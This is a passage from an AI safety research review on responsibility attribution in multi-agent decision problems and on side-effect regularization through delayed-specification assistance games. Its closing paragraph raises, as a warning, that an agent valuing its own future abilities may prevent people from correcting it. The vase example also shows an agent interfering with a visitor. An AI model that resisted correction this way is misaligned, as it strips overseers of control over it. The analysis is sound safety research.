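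The usual test looks for a smallest set of actions without which the outcome would not have happened. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water at the first of two opportunities, but would otherwise have done so at the second. Saving the victim requires changing both actions, so the test counts the assassin's restraint at the second opportunity as part of the cause of death.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by counting an action as part of the cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the alternative course of events. Otherwise, changing the action is a contingency, which is needed to alter the outcome but isn't part of the cause. At the second opportunity, the assassin would have known that the water wasn't poisoned, so only the first action is a cause.

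An existing measure then calculates an agent's responsibility by dividing the number of its actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and contingency. It uses whichever cause gives the highest result. The assassin's responsibility is 1/2, but it would be 1 if they had not planned a second attempt. An agent could thus reduce its responsibility by being more determined to do harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own actions in the contingency out of the denominator, which gives 1 in both cases.

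The definitions were tested on a card game for two teams of two, with 50 games for each of five deck sizes. In the six-round games, where the losing team made 12 decisions, a leading earlier definition wrongly listed at least two decisions as causes half of the time. Correcting such errors, along with causes that included unnecessary actions, changed the players' responsibility. The largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. The tests assumed the noise was fully known.

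*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) drops that assumption. It infers the noise from the recorded states and actions using a Gumbel-max model, draws ten samples of the noise, calculates responsibility for each sample and averages the results. Trying every combination of changed actions takes a lot of computation, so the paper uses a tree search that skips those that can't affect the answer. The table compares the simulation steps needed for one game with ten cards per player when the noise is known.

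| Game | Tree search, at most | Exhaustive search, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | 420,000 | More than 10 billion |
| Spades | 350,000 | More than 6.2 billion |

When the noise was unknown, the largest error in any player's responsibility was at most 0.25 in over 75% of runs with 50,000 steps per sample. Some error remained no matter how long the search ran.

In the dark room, we treat crossing as the agent's only relevant action and the human's behaviour as noise. When the vase is found broken, the agent's true responsibility is 1 if the vase would otherwise have survived and 0 if not. Averaging over the possible noise gives 0.31, which is wrong by 0.69 in the first case and by 0.31 in the second. More computation makes the 0.31 more precise but can't determine which case occurred. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also gave their method the full record of states, which the players never saw,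 so an agent judging itself from its own history would have less information.

### When only the objective is hidden

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) use partial observation differently in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. Their agent sees the whole state of the world but doesn't know its true reward function. A human knows the function and reveals it at a random time, after which the agent maximizes it. They call this a **delayed-specification assistance game**. Side effects matter here because they can make the true objective harder to achieve once the agent learns it.

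If the human reveals the objective with probability p at each step, the best policy until then is the one that maximizes

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The averages run over the possible true reward functions R, and V_R(s) is the most the agent could earn from s onwards if R were the true one. The first term is the task as the agent understands it so far, and the second is its ability to pursue whatever the objective turns out to be. This reduces the game to an ordinary Markov decision process, which is much easier to solve than a POMDP in general.

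Turner and colleagues used the game to score attainable utility in two gridworlds, revealing the objective at step 10 of 20. In the box environment, an agent with the penalty outscored one without it for 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In the other, where the agent has to avoid bumping into a pacing human, the figure was 49%. Removing the absolute value from the penalty, which gives the agent a bonus for losing abilities, led to the same behaviour. The two environments therefore provide little evidence about which formula is right. They also don't test for interference, because neither contains damage that happens by default.

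The game does permit interference. Suppose the true objective gives a reward of 1 per step either for an intact vase or for a broken one, with equal probability. The average reward is then 1/2 in every state, so the agent effectively has no task until the human speaks. The agent can break an intact vase but can't mend a broken one. At γ = 0.99, the average future value is 99.5 with an intact vase and 50 with a broken one. If a visitor would break the vase 10% of the time and the agent learns its objective just afterwards, blocking the visitor raises the expected value by 0.1 × 49.5, or about 5 steps of full reward.

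Adding a baseline to the formula makes no difference. Turner and colleagues show that the same policies are optimal for

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(s′) − V_R(s)]

where R̄ is the average reward and s′ is the state the baseline policy would have reached. This looks like an impact penalty, but the agent can't influence V_R(s′), so that term adds the same amount to every policy's total. The baseline matters in relative reachability and attainable utility because they ignore gains or take absolute values. A plain difference lets the baseline cancel out.

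Whether blocking the visitor is a mistake depends on the agent's purpose. If the agent has the right probabilities for which objective is the true one, saving the vase serves the human better on average. But by the standard of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent should leave the visitor alone.

The game also assumes that the agent cannot affect when the human reveals the objective. Outside the model, an agent that values its own future abilities may gain by preventing people from correcting it, as Turner and colleagues warn. For example, the visitor it blocks could be the person coming to reveal the objective.
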